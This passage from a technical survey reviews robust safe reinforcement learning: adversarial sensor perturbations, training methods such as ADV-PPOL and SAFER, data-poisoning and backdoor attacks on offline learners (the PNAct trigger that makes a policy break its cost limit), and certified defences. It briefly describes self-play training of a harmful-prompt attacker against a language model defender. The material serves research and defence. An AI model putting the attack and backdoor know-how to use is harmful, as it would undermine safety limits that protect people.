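The theorem says that T is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. To see why, apply T to two guesses U and V and subtract the results. The f terms are identical and cancel. What remains is γ times a weighted average of the differences U(s′) − V(s′), and an average cannot exceed the largest difference:

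> max over s of |(TU)(s) − (TV)(s)| ≤ γ × max over s of |U(s) − V(s)|

If U is the true value, T leaves it unchanged, so each application of T to V multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ. The experiments use γ = 0.995, so 919 applications reduce an error of 100 to less than 1.

This result is modest because, with ν fixed, π∘ν is just another policy on the true states, and standard theory already shows that repeated updates converge to the value of any fixed policy. The theorem also assumes an exact value for every state, whereas the experiments approximate it with neural networks.

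More importantly, the theorem does not prove that the training loop converges, so only experiments can show whether it works in practice. Step 2 changes π and step 5 changes ν, so the correct values change every epoch. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the policy and the multiplier settle at a local optimum under suitable step sizes and bounded noise, but that work covers ordinary constrained training, where no adversary changes in response to the policy. With such an adversary, a policy could learn to withstand one perturbation, then lose that resistance while adapting to a different one in the next epoch.

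### Results on six simulated robots

Liu and colleagues trained both versions on the six tasks of their attack study, again with a cost limit of 5, five training seeds and 50 test episodes per attack. The table shows natural reward (the reward without perturbation) and the cost under the two critic-based adversaries.

| Task | Natural reward, ordinary training | Natural reward, trained on maximum-cost | Natural reward, trained on maximum-reward | Trained on maximum-cost: cost under maximum-cost / maximum-reward attack | Trained on maximum-reward: cost under maximum-cost / maximum-reward attack |
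|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 560.86 | 505.76 | 497.67 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346.10 | 263.24 | 226.18 | 3.00 / 13.48 | 3.58 / 6.62 |
| Ant-Run | 703.11 | 615.40 | 596.14 | 2.21 / 5.30 | 0.96 / 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | 446.83 | 270.25 | 274.69 | 1.44 / 8.99 | 2.21 / 1.66 |
| Drone-Circle | 706.94 | 309.83 | 358.23 | 0.88 / 11.16 | 6.77 / 2.44 |
| Ant-Circle | 186.71 | 121.57 | 123.13 | 1.90 / 9.00 | 5.72 / 3.00 |

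Without robust training, the maximum-cost adversary raised the cost in Car-Run to 184. Training against that adversary reduces the cost to about zero. In all six tasks, policies trained this way stay within the limit when the same adversary attacks them.

The same policies exceed the limit under the maximum-reward adversary in five of the six tasks, with the highest cost, 13.48, in Drone-Run. This can happen because the gradient search does not find the worst case, and a policy trained on the perturbations it does find learns to resist only those.

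Training against the maximum-reward adversary works somewhat better. Those policies exceed the limit in three of the twelve combinations of task and attack in the table, and by less than 2 each time. This fits the earlier finding that the maximum-reward search usually causes more harm to PPO-Lagrangian policies. However, in Drone-Circle under MAD, the attack that changes the action as much as possible, these policies have a cost of 12.33, compared with 7.64 for the policies trained against the maximum-cost adversary. Averaged over five attacks, the cost of both versions stays below 4 in every task, but a real attacker would choose a more harmful attack than the average.

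Training against the maximum-cost adversary lowers natural reward by 10% to 24% in the Run tasks and by 35% to 56% in the Circle tasks. One plausible reason for the difference is the layout of the tasks. A Run robot can stay away from the corridor walls and still run forward, but a Circle robot earns the most reward near a circle that extends beyond the permitted strip, so staying away from the strip's edge keeps it further from where the reward is highest.

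Part of this loss disappears under attack, because the attack also lowers the ordinary policy's reward. In Drone-Circle, the maximum-cost adversary reduces that reward from 707 to 153, while the policy trained against this adversary earns 394 under the same attack. The adversarially trained policy earns more under attack than without it, so its low cost is unlikely to come from early crashes.

The drone results also vary a lot. In Drone-Run, the cost of 13.48 has a standard deviation of 13.8 and the natural reward of 226 has a standard deviation of 74, so small differences between the two versions there mean little.

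### Random noise instead of an adversary

A much simpler method is to add random noise to the observations during training. Liu and colleagues found that this preserves most of the natural reward in every task except Ant-Circle, where the reward falls from 187 to 140. It also protects against random noise fairly well. It reduces the cost under noise from 16.66 to 1.00 in Car-Run and from 20.53 to 1.22 in Drone-Run, but the cost in Drone-Circle is still 7.26.

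Training with noise does little to protect a policy against an adversary. In Car-Run, the cost under the maximum-cost adversary is 183.78, almost the same as without robust training. In Car-Circle, this cost is 70.90, higher than the ordinary policy's 38.56. The one good result is in Drone-Run, where it falls to 0.04, but the maximum-reward adversary still raises the cost to 33.31.

Random noise is a weak substitute for adversarial perturbations in training. Suppose an observation has n channels, the adversary can shift each by up to ε, and every channel affects the steering equally strongly. An adversary shifts all the channels in the harmful direction, so their combined effect is n times the largest effect of one channel. Independent shifts drawn uniformly from the same range partly cancel, and their typical combined effect is √(n/3) times that of one channel at its largest. The adversary's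 effect is therefore about 2.4 times the typical random effect with two channels and about 7.7 times with 20. Noise training rarely exposes the policy to anything close to the worst perturbation, especially when there are many channels.

### Penalising changes in the policy's output

SA-PPOL adapts a method that Zhang and colleagues designed in 2020 for ordinary reinforcement learning. It gathers its trajectories without perturbation. Afterwards, it computes a false reading s̃ for each recorded state s and adds a penalty to the training loss:

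> β × D(π(s), π(s̃))

Here D is again the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The learner uses π(s) as the target and adjusts only π(s̃) to match it, so that false readings change the policy's actions less.

The original version finds s̃ with the MAD attack. In all six tasks, it keeps at least 85% of the ordinary policy's natural reward, but its cost is above 11 under each of the two critic-based adversaries. In Car-Circle, the maximum-cost adversary raises the cost to 126.30. The penalty applies only to states that the policy visits without perturbation. An attack can lead the car into other states, and the policy is not trained to recover from them. ADV-PPOL gathers data in those states because its policy acts under attack during training.

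Liu and colleagues also tried SA-PPOL with their own two adversaries in place of MAD. In four cases the robots nearly stopped earning reward. Natural reward fell to 0.30 in Drone-Run, 114.34 in Ant-Run and 0.63 in Ant-Circle with the maximum-reward adversary, and to 0.65 in Ant-Circle with the maximum-cost adversary. Three of these four policies had zero cost under every attack because a robot that barely moves breaks no rule. To avoid favoring such policies, the comparison excludes any that earn less than 30% of the ordinary policy's natural reward.

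They explain this as the penalty and the adversary together training good behaviour out of the policy. The maximum-reward adversary searches for a reading s̃ at which the policy takes a high-reward action. The penalty then makes the policy replace that action with the lower-reward action it takes at s. Suppose a car uses 40% throttle at a spot that calls for caution, but would use 80% at a nearby reading. The penalty lowers the throttle at the nearby reading towards 40%, even though on other trips that reading is true and 80% is the right choice. As this happens around every state, the policy loses its most rewarding actions and stops exploring the states they lead to. The maximum-cost adversary can have the same effect because high cost and high reward often go together in these tasks.

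This account is consistent with failures being more frequent with the maximum-reward adversary, but the experiments do not isolate the cause. A smaller β might have prevented some of the failures, but Liu and colleagues do not report testing one.

They conclude that KL regularisation does not work well for safe reinforcement learning, but one of their results is an exception. In Car-Run, SA-PPOL with the maximum-cost adversary has a natural reward of 552, which is 46 more than ADV-PPOL, and its costs of 3.28 and 2.73 under the two critic-based adversaries are within the limit of 5. A designer who only needs to meet the limit would prefer it in that task. In each of the other five tasks, it either exceeds the limit or earns almost no reward.

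### Other base algorithms and a repeat of the experiment

Liu and colleagues repeated the training on the two car tasks with FOCOPS. Under the critic-based adversaries, the ordinary FOCOPS policies had costs between 25 and 49, while the adversarially trained policies all had costs below 2. In Car-Circle, training against the maximum-reward adversary left FOCOPS's natural reward unchanged at about 305 but reduced PPO-Lagrangian's by 39%. This comparison slightly favors FOCOPS, because its ordinary policy earned only 304 there, against 447 for PPO-Lagrangian, so it had less reward to lose. Liu and colleagues left robust training for off-policy methods to later work.

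Xu and colleagues independently tested ADV-PPOL with the maximum-cost adversary on two car tasks and two tasks with a rolling ball, using ten seeds. Their rewards for ordinary policies differ from those of Liu and colleagues, so the set-ups are not identical, but the pattern is similar. In Car-Run, the cost under the maximum-cost adversary fell from 282 to 0.44, and natural reward fell by 6%. In Ball-Circle, the cost fell from 76.36 to 8.58 and natural reward by 31%.

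They then tested the policies with perturbations that build up from one step to the next and are meant to both raise cost and lower reward. Costs stayed below 3 in the two car tasks but reached 25.32 in Ball-Circle and 29.32 in Ball-Run. Their own method, which they designed for such perturbations, reduced these to 3.84 and 1.56. However, it did worse than ADV-PPOL in all four tasks against the ordinary maximum-cost adversary, which ADV-PPOL had trained against.

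### A hybrid car's battery

*Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV* (Yan and Sun, 2024) applied the same methods to a simulated Toyota hybrid car on a standard 10.93 km test cycle. The policy sees the battery's charge and the car's speed, and chooses the engine's power. Its reward is the negative of the fuel burned in grams, so a reward of −334 means 334 grams burned. Its cost measures how far the charge strays outside a permitted band. Real cars estimate charge from voltage, current and other signals, so errors in this observation are unavoidable. The study used ε = 0.015 and four training seeds.

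| Training method | Natural reward | Natural cost | Cost under maximum-cost attack | Cost under maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO-Lagrangian | −334.05 | 3.83 | 5.27 | 10.31 |
| Random noise | −345.00 | 1.61 | 2.52 | 6.02 |
| ADV-PPOL, maximum-cost | −341.64 | 2.68 | 3.25 | 6.17 |
| ADV-PPOL, maximum-reward | −340.61 | 1.57 | 2.63 | 3.43 |
| SA-PPOL, original | −324.29 | 30.14 | 33.82 | 43.77 |
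| SA-PPOL, maximum-cost | −315.97 | 23.82 | 25.96 | 35.26 |
| SA-PPOL, maximum-reward | −1,113.52 | 201.15 | 202.15 | 203.16 |

Both versions of ADV-PPOL make the policy more robust here while using only about 2% more fuel than the ordinary policy. Training with random noise works almost as well as adversarial training, and slightly better than ADV-PPOL with the maximum-cost adversary, probably because the policy has only two observations. The ordinary policy was also less fragile to begin with. Attacks at most tripled its cost, whereas in the robot tasks they often raised it more than tenfold.

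SA-PPOL with the maximum-reward adversary failed again. Its reward has a standard deviation of 1,491.6 across runs, so it probably failed far worse on some seeds than on others. Yan and Sun count the other six methods as successful, but this is generous to the other two versions of SA-PPOL, which save fuel by letting the battery leave its permitted band. Even without an attack, their cost is six to eight times that of the ordinary policy.

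### Simulated driving with learned adversaries

Two recent driving studies replace the critic-based search with an adversary that trains as an agent, which lets it plan several steps ahead. Both use a left turn across oncoming traffic in the traffic simulator SUMO, where the policy controls only acceleration. The adversary earns 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It chooses a target acceleration for the car, and a gradient search then finds a false reading that makes the policy choose an acceleration close to the target.

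*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents IGCARL, which trains the policy under attack with two constraints, each with its own multiplier. The first limits the collision risk, as estimated by the adversary's critic, of the actions the policy would take on true, unperturbed readings. The second limits how much a perturbation changes the action. ADV-PPOL constrains the cost under attack, whereas IGCARL discourages collisions under attack through a penalty in the reward.

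At ε = 0.05, the IGCARL policy collided in 12.83% of episodes, compared with 31.83% for the best earlier robust method and 92.33% for SAC-Lagrangian, which trains with a cost constraint but no adversary. IGCARL's success rate was 87.17%, up from 68.17% for the best earlier robust method. The paper reports this gain of 19 percentage points as a relative improvement of 27.9%. At ε = 0.01, IGCARL collided more often than SAC-Lagrangian (4.0% against 1.4%). At ε = 0.03, it collided in 25.50% of episodes, about twice as often as at 0.05. A larger perturbation set cannot weaken the best attack on a given policy, so either the adversary missed better attacks at 0.05 or the two figures come from separately trained policies.

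Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* that most moments in a drive are harmless, so constant attacks teach the policy needless caution. They let the adversary attack at most 5 steps in an episode of up to 30. Because this leaves few attacked steps to learn from, the learner stores them in a separate buffer and draws half of each training batch from it. A KL constraint on the attacked steps keeps the policy's response to a false reading close to its response to the true one. The method has no separate cost threshold, and collisions count only as a penalty in the reward.

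The policy collided in 3.67% of episodes at ε = 0.03 and 4.40% at ε = 0.05, compared with 31.83% and 50.50% for SAC-Lagrangian under the same limited attacks. At ε = 0.07, the policy's collision rate rose to 38.67%. Without attacks, neither it nor a plain PPO policy collided, but it drove about 15% slower than the PPO policy, averaging 10.98 metres per second. Both driving studies penalise changes in the policy's output, as SA-PPOL does, and neither policy stopped driving. Unlike SA-PPOL, they also train on trips under attack, so the training data include the consequences of the policy's actions during those attacks.

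### Language models and physical robots

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) applies a similar framework to language models, modeling text generation as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and separate learned costs measure harms such as toxicity, each with its own limit. Adversarial perturbations affect the transition rule instead of the observation.

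*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker that writes harmful prompts alongside a defender that answers them. Safety is part of the reward in a zero-sum game, with no separate cost limit. The paper's constraints restrict only which policies the two players may use, for example by requiring a set format. Its theorem is that, at an equilibrium, the defender answers every permitted attack safely. Like the Bellman result, the theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium.

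Evidence from physical robots is limited. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) tested constrained training on a real six-legged robot, aiming to make walking safer and transfer from the simulator easier. *LiRA* (2024) used an adversary to prepare a real four-legged robot for pushes, some nearly as strong as the robot's weight. Small disturbances taught the robot nothing, and the strongest could topple and damage it, so the method keeps the adversary at a moderate strength. LiRA thus manages risk by weakening the adversary, whereas ADV-PPOL limits expected cost. There appear to be no published hardware tests that combine a cost threshold with an adversary in training, and all the results above for policies trained with both come from simulators.

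## Robust training from unperturbed and recorded data

ADV-PPOL makes a policy robust by attacking it while it gathers data, so the car crosses the line during training. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a road, feeding false positions to a moving car would cause the accidents that safe reinforcement learning is meant to prevent. *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes SAFER, a method for training a robust policy from benign data, meaning trips on which nobody attacked the agent. SAFER perturbs the readings after the trip, when no car will act on them. It also reuses stored trips, whereas ADV-PPOL discards each batch after one round of training.

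### Why adding an adversary to stored data fails

SAFER builds on the off-policy algorithm CVPO, from the same group. Liu and colleagues also tested two simpler ways to combine CVPO with an adversary. In ADV-CVPO, the adversary attacks the policy while it acts, as in ADV-PPOL, and the replay buffer stores each false reading with the action, reward, cost and next state that followed. ADV-EM-CVPO collects data without attacks and replaces the true reading with a false one only when the learner draws a record from the buffer.

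ADV-CVPO and ADV-EM-CVPO both fail even when nobody attacks the finished policy. ADV-CVPO earns a natural reward of 0.42 in Car-Circle, where ordinary CVPO earns 297.20. It learns to fly in Drone-Run, but its natural cost there is 38.0 against a limit of 5, and its natural cost in Ant-Run is 79.08. ADV-EM-CVPO earns a natural reward of only 19.06 in Car-Circle, and its natural cost is between 13 and 22 in every task.

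The authors argue that a policy's behaviour on perturbed readings does not determine its behaviour on true ones, so training on perturbed readings alone may never converge and can degrade what the policy has learned about the unperturbed task. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different difficulty, which is that an adversary that learns from experience needs trajectories from one fixed policy, but an off-policy learner changes its policy constantly.

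Another possible cause is the data used to train the critics. In the published algorithms, ADV-PPOL refits its critics on true states, while the two CVPO variants train theirs on false readings. Suppose the car is 5 cm from the line, the adversary reports 15 cm, and the car drifts over. The buffer then records that driving straight at 15 cm led to a cost. After enough such records, the cost critic predicts danger in safe places, and the best remaining choice may be to stand still. That would be consistent with a reward of 0.42, but no experiment has separated this cause from the others.

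### How SAFER works

SAFER splits each policy update into two stages. It first calculates how the policy should act in a sample of recorded states, then trains the network to act that way.

1. The current policy drives without attacks, and the learner stores the trips in the replay buffer.
2. The learner draws a batch of recorded steps and updates the critics Q_r and Q_c on the true states.
3. In each of these states it samples 32 actions from the current policy (64 for the ant) and scores them with both critics.
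4. From the scores it computes an improved distribution over actions, q.
5. The maximum-cost adversary searches for a harmful false reading ν(s) near each state s. As in ADV-PPOL, ε starts small and grows.
6. The learner takes between 6 and 15 gradient steps that bring the network's output closer to q, both when the input is s and when it is ν(s).

Step 4 solves this problem:

> choose q to maximise E[Q_r(s, a)], subject to E[Q_c(s, a)] ≤ κ and E[D(q, π)] ≤ δ

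The states come from the buffer and the actions from q. D is again the KL divergence, and its limit δ keeps q close to the current policy π, because the critics are unreliable for actions that π rarely takes. The objective and the cost constraint are linear in q and the divergence is convex, so the problem has no misleading local optima. Attaching a multiplier to each constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in closed form:

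> q(a | s) = π(a | s) × exp[ (Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)) / η ] / Z(s)

Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier λ sets how much weight cost gets relative to reward, as in the primal-dual method. The multiplier for the limit δ is η, which controls how strongly q favours the actions with the best scores. A tight limit makes η large, which leaves q almost the same as π.

Suppose the current policy is equally likely to follow a bend or to cut it. Following has Q_r = 10 and Q_c = 2, while cutting has Q_r = 12 and Q_c = 6. With η = 2 and no weight on cost (λ = 0), q would cut the bend with probability 0.73. At λ = 1, the scores Q_r − λQ_c are 8 for following and 6 for cutting, and the probability of cutting falls to 0.27. Raising η to 10 increases it to 0.45, close to the current policy's 0.5.

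The learner finds both multipliers by minimising a convex function of two numbers:

> g(η, λ) = λκ + ηδ + η E_s[ log E_a[ exp( (Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)) / η ) ] ]

Here the actions come from π. The learner solves this from scratch at every update, so λ doesn't accumulate past violations, unlike the running sum in the primal-dual method. λ depends entirely on the critics, and a cost critic that underestimates danger makes it too low.

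The second stage is supervised learning. The network, π_new, is trained to maximise

> E[log π_new(a | s)] + E[log π_new(a | ν(s))], with a drawn from q(· | s)

π_new must stay within a KL divergence ξ of the old policy on true readings, and its output on false readings must stay within ξ̃ of the old policy's output in the true state. The target always comes from the true state, so the learner can train on the right response to a false reading without a car acting on that reading.

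The car that holds 30 cm from the line steers 0.05 degrees towards it for every centimetre above that. At a reading of 40 cm, the network now receives two different targets: 0.5 degrees towards the line if the car really is at 40 cm, and straight ahead if it is at 30 cm and the adversary has added 10. With equal weight on both, the network learns to output 0.25 degrees, and the car drives straight at a reading of 35 cm. Under attack, the car holds 25 cm instead of 20, and more weight on the false readings would bring it closer to 30.

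SAFER applies the threshold κ to the cost that the critic predicts for an undisturbed policy. It never measures cost under attack during training, so protection against attacks has to come from the second stage.

### Why the clean readings are needed

Liu and colleagues prove that if a fixed adversary shows the same reading in two different states, there are two different policies that become identical once perturbed. Suppose a car's sensor reports its distance from the lane line in steps of 10 cm, from 0 to 100. The adversary adds 10 to every reading except 100, the maximum. It therefore shows 100 at both 90 cm and 100 cm, and it never shows 0. Two policies that differ only at a reading of 0, where one might steer back into the lane and the other might continue across the line, behave identically under this attack. Training only on perturbed readings cannot distinguish them, but an unattacked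 car will eventually get a reading of 0.

The adversary in SAFER changes with the policy, so SAFER also proves a version for the maximum-cost and maximum-reward adversaries. This version assumes that the worst attack within ε would remain the worst if the perturbation set were slightly larger. SAFER calls such conditions mild, but when an attack already pushes every reading to the edge of the set, a larger set would usually allow a worse attack.

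In the experiments, removing the clean part of the second stage reduced natural reward from 258.63 to 9.06 in Car-Circle, from 496.11 to 37.64 in Ant-Run, and from 193.26 to zero in Drone-Run.

### Results

The table gives average reward and cost over three conditions: no attack, the maximum-cost attack and the maximum-reward attack. Each figure covers five training seeds and 50 episodes, and the cost limit is again 5.

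| Task | Ordinary CVPO: reward / cost | ADV-CVPO: reward / cost | ADV-PPOL: reward / cost | SAFER: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 629.35 / 21.91 | 10.89 / 0.04 | 527.27 / 1.16 | 632.39 / 0.82 |
| Car-Circle | 276.33 / 32.11 | 0.49 / 0.00 | 306.81 / 0.25 | 301.84 / 0.14 |
| Drone-Run | 362.87 / 44.93 | 272.33 / 52.70 | 276.30 / 0.68 | 208.14 / 0.44 |
| Ant-Run | 694.50 / 83.84 | 322.32 / 74.13 | 649.69 / 0.62 | 522.24 / 0.83 |

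SAFER is about as safe as ADV-PPOL, and its highest average cost under either attack is 1.99, in Ball-Circle. According to the paper's abstract, it achieves the same reward as on-policy methods, but this holds only for the Circle tasks. Its reward is 20% higher than ADV-PPOL's in Ball-Circle and 2% lower in Car-Circle, but 25% lower in Drone-Run and 20% lower in Ant-Run.

ADV-PPOL does much better here than in the group's 2022 study. Its cost in Drone-Run under the maximum-reward attack is 0.55 instead of 13.48, with the same ε and cost limit. Training details evidently affect the results a great deal, so small differences between the two methods are weak evidence that either is better. The true worst-case cost may also be higher, because both attacks are gradient searches.

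The stronger argument for SAFER is that, in all four tasks, it reached a given reward with far fewer accumulated violations during training than the on-policy methods did. The gap is large enough to be plotted on a logarithmic scale. Violations still occur because even an unattacked agent makes mistakes while it learns. The comparison also leaves out other off-policy methods, on the grounds that none of them produced a safe and robust policy, so it cannot separate the reduction in violations due to avoiding attacks from the reduction due to reusing data.

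### What the safety depends on

Liu and colleagues removed the two parts of the second stage that use false readings, one at a time. Without the KL limit on false readings, average cost rose from 0.14 to 23.53 in Car-Circle and from 0.82 to 5.77 in Ball-Circle. In Drone-Run and Ant-Run, removing the limit mainly reduced reward, which fell from 522.24 to 146.43 in Ant-Run. Without the fit to q on false readings, cost stayed below 2 in every task, but reward in Ant-Run fell to 179.

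The cost under attack depends heavily on the value of the limit ξ̃. In Ant-Run, raising ξ̃ from 0.05 to 0.12 increased the cost under the worse of the two attacks from 0.15 to 12.02. In Car-Circle, raising it from 0.01 to 0.09 increased that cost from 0 to 5.76, while reward under the same attack rose from 245 to 333. Setting κ to 5 therefore doesn't guarantee a cost of at most 5 under attack, so a designer has to try different values of ξ̃ and measure the cost of each. The main experiments used values from 0.012 to 0.06, depending on the task.

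The paper reports two limitations. The two-stage update needs more computation than a policy-gradient method such as PPO, so training is slower. The experiments cover only simple tasks because off-policy critics struggle to predict costs that are rare and far in the future. The paper leaves harder benchmarks such as Safety Gym to later work.

SAFER's critics also leave out future attacks. Nakanishi and colleagues include them in an off-policy critic for ordinary reward. When the adversary's gain equals the learner's loss, the adversary's value function is the negative of the learner's, so one critic can serve both and the adversary needs no separate training runs. Alternating training needs about twice as many environment steps. Their method has no cost threshold, though a separate cost critic could in principle use the same idea, with an adversary that maximises cost. *Robust Policy Optimization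 via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) also has no cost threshold, and estimates worst-case reward by reweighting ordinary trajectories.

### Safe learning from a fixed dataset

All these methods still have the agent gather new trips. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of records, such as a company's driving logs. The main problem is that the critic may overestimate the value of actions that the records don't contain, and the agent can't make new trips to correct the mistake.

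Few methods combine learning from a fixed dataset with a cost threshold and robustness to perturbations. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assembles 17 representative algorithms in one library and tests them under 273 perturbation settings. None of its robust offline methods has a cost constraint, and the robust methods that do have one all learn by interacting with the environment.

*Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) introduces WSAC, which has a cost constraint and an adversary, but the adversary chooses critics instead of false readings. Suppose the logs come from a careful driver who almost never cut a bend. One cost critic predicts a cost of 1 for cutting and another predicts 8, and both fit the logs equally well. The adversary gives the learner the critic that predicts 8. Critics that fit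 the logs mostly agree about the driver's own actions, so the policy loses little by staying near them.

The policy solves the outer problem of a bi-level optimisation:

> choose π to maximise A_r − λ × max(A_c, 0)

A_r is the extra reward that the reward critic predicts for π compared with the recorded actions, and A_c is the extra cost that the cost critic predicts for the same comparison. In the inner problem, the adversary picks a reward critic that makes A_r low and a cost critic that makes A_c high, with a penalty for critics that fit the data badly. The multiplier λ is fixed at a large value. A primal-dual method would adjust λ during training, but it would need accurate cost estimates for every policy tried, including dangerous ones that no reasonable dataset covers.

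With enough data, and critics flexible enough to represent the true values, the new policy earns at least as much reward as the policy that produced the records. It exceeds the cost threshold by at most 1/λ more than that policy does. With N records, the statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data. Because the guarantee is relative to the recorded policy, the new policy may break the limit if the recorded driver did.

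On four simulated tasks, with cost scaled so that the limit is 1, WSAC had costs between 0.27 and 0.67. None of the six comparison methods stayed within the limit on all four tasks. WSAC's normalised rewards were low on the two harder tasks, at 0.13 and 0.07. The tests show that WSAC can handle gaps in the data, but not how it would perform with a faulty sensor, because they did not perturb the policy's observations.

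Augmentation adds artificial records to the dataset. In *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*, Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026) move a recorded step part of the way towards a neighbour, shifting the state, action, reward and next state by the same fraction. The neighbour is either the step before or after it in the same trajectory, or the most similar state anywhere in the dataset. Mixing two random records, as is common with images, can produce physically impossible motion, and they prove a bound on the error from mixing that grows with the distance between the records. The method improved robustness to noise and to adversarial attacks on observations.

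It has no cost constraint, and adding one would take some care because interpolated costs can be wrong. If a record just inside the line has a cost of 0 and its neighbour just outside has a cost of 1, the point halfway between them would get a cost of 0.5, although a real car there would be either over the line, with a cost of 1, or not, with a cost of 0.

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, argue that ordinary offline training cannot provide some kinds of robustness. They study perturbations to actions, such as those a faulty motor would cause. Suppose a bend requires three degrees of steering and a fault turns the wheels one and a half times as far as the policy commands. The correct command is then two degrees, but the logs of a healthy car contain a command of three. Offline methods usually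 forbid large departures from recorded actions, so they rule out this correction. False sensor readings are less of a problem, because a policy can learn to ignore small changes in its input while still choosing recorded actions.

Their solution trains offline on clean data, then drops the restriction and continues online with perturbed actions. An evolutionary search against the offline policy finds the perturbations in advance, and a schedule adjusts how often they occur. This gave more robust policies on simulated legged robots than offline training alone or online training from scratch. The method has no cost constraint either, and its online stage again disturbs the agent while it is moving, which is the risk SAFER was designed to avoid.

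### Poisoned records

Every method so far assumes that the recorded rewards and costs are correct. In the bend example, q cut the corner with probability 0.27 because the critic predicted a future cost of 6 for cutting. If someone has changed the recorded costs so that the critic predicts 0, cutting scores 12 against 8 for following, and at η = 2 the probability of cutting rises to 0.88. The second stage of SAFER then trains the policy to cut the corner at every nearby sensor reading as well. The policy becomes robust to small sensor errors, but it has learned the wrong behaviour.

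Small changes to a dataset can greatly reduce the reward a learned policy earns. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that alters rare sequences of behaviour, such as turns in a log of mostly straight driving, to resemble common ones. The learner has few examples of these sequences even before the attack. Changing 1% of the records, with each value shifted by at most 5%, cut reward by 83% on average across four tasks and four learning algorithms. When the attack could use features from a trained network, it cut reward by 90%. A standard anomaly detector did no better on the poisoned data than on clean data. The study measured reward and not cost, but a careful driver's logs probably contain few recoveries from dangerous situations, so the same weakness should matter for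 safety. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later attack that spreads one overall budget of changes across the dataset instead of limiting each record separately.

*PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies cost directly. The attacker controls the training process, as an outside contractor might, and plants a backdoor. The trained policy meets the cost threshold in normal use but breaks it when a trigger appears in the observation. The backdoor is also hard to notice because reward doesn't fall. Testing the policy with small perturbations would miss the backdoor unless the trigger was in the perturbation set.

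Some defences make training less sensitive to bad records. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) looks for network weights at which the training loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The hypothesis is that corrupted data lead to narrow, unreliable solutions. The method improved two existing offline algorithms, including one designed for corrupted data, under both random and adversarial corruption. Zhou and colleagues suggest generating extra data for rarely visited situations and filtering out implausible sequences, but have not tested either idea.

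Certificates bound the damage that any attack of a given size can do. *COPA* (2022) gave the first certificates for offline reinforcement learning against general poisoning. It adapts a method from image classification that trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their votes, so each poisoned trajectory can corrupt only one vote. Its bounds on reward require a finite set of actions and a deterministic environment.

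Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed both restrictions with differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated noise during training so that no small group of records can change the result much. If J is the expected return after training on clean data, then training on poisoned data gives at least

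> e^(−p) × (J − bδ)

Here b is the highest possible return and δ is a small probability that the privacy guarantee fails. p measures how much the poisoned records can influence the result, so it grows with their number. At p = 0.69 and a negligible δ, the policy keeps at least half its return. In the experiments, the certified loss stayed within 50% with up to 7% of the data poisoned, whereas the limit for *COPA* was 0.008% of the data.

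Liu, Cullen and colleagues certify actions and reward, not cost, but the lemma behind their bound also includes an upper bound that would apply to any bounded total, including cost. At p = 0.69, a policy with an expected cost of 2 after clean training could reach about 4 after poisoning, which is still within a limit of 5. A policy whose expected cost is already at that limit, as the best safe policy's is in a task with tempting policies, could reach about 10.

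## Perturbing how the environment responds

The policy acts on the true state s, but the adversary makes the next state s′ worse than expected. For example, a car with perfect sensors may steer two degrees and still cross the line because the road is wet and it slides further than it did in the simulator. Learning to discount suspicious readings helps against observation adversaries but not against this kind. The policy has to avoid states where an unlucky slide would be dangerous.

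### A cost limit for every model

A transition model p gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Ordinary training uses one such model, the nominal model p̂, which is usually the simulator. A robust CMDP has a whole set P of models, and the policy must stay within the cost threshold under all of them:

> choose π to maximise the lowest V_r(π, p) over p in P, subject to V_c(π, p) ≤ κ for every p in P

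The worst model for reward is not necessarily the worst for cost. A headwind lowers the car's reward by slowing it, while ice raises its cost by sending it over the line. Unlike the two-level problem for observations, this formulation therefore also guards against models that harm only reward. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) credits the formulation to two 2021 papers, one led by Daniel Mankowitz and the other by Reazul Russel.

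Most methods assume that P is rectangular, meaning that the adversary picks a model separately for each state and action. It can put ice on one bend and leave the next one dry, even if real weather would affect both. This makes the set more pessimistic than reality but keeps the mathematics manageable. Without the assumption, even calculating the worst-case cost of a given policy is NP-hard (no known method is fast on every instance), according to *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

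With a rectangular set, a cost critic can learn the worst case by the usual update with one change:

> Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ × the highest expected V_c(s′) over the models allowed at (s, a)

The V_c on the right is itself a worst-case value, so this critic's estimates include the effect of future perturbations, unlike those of the critic used in the gradient search for false readings.

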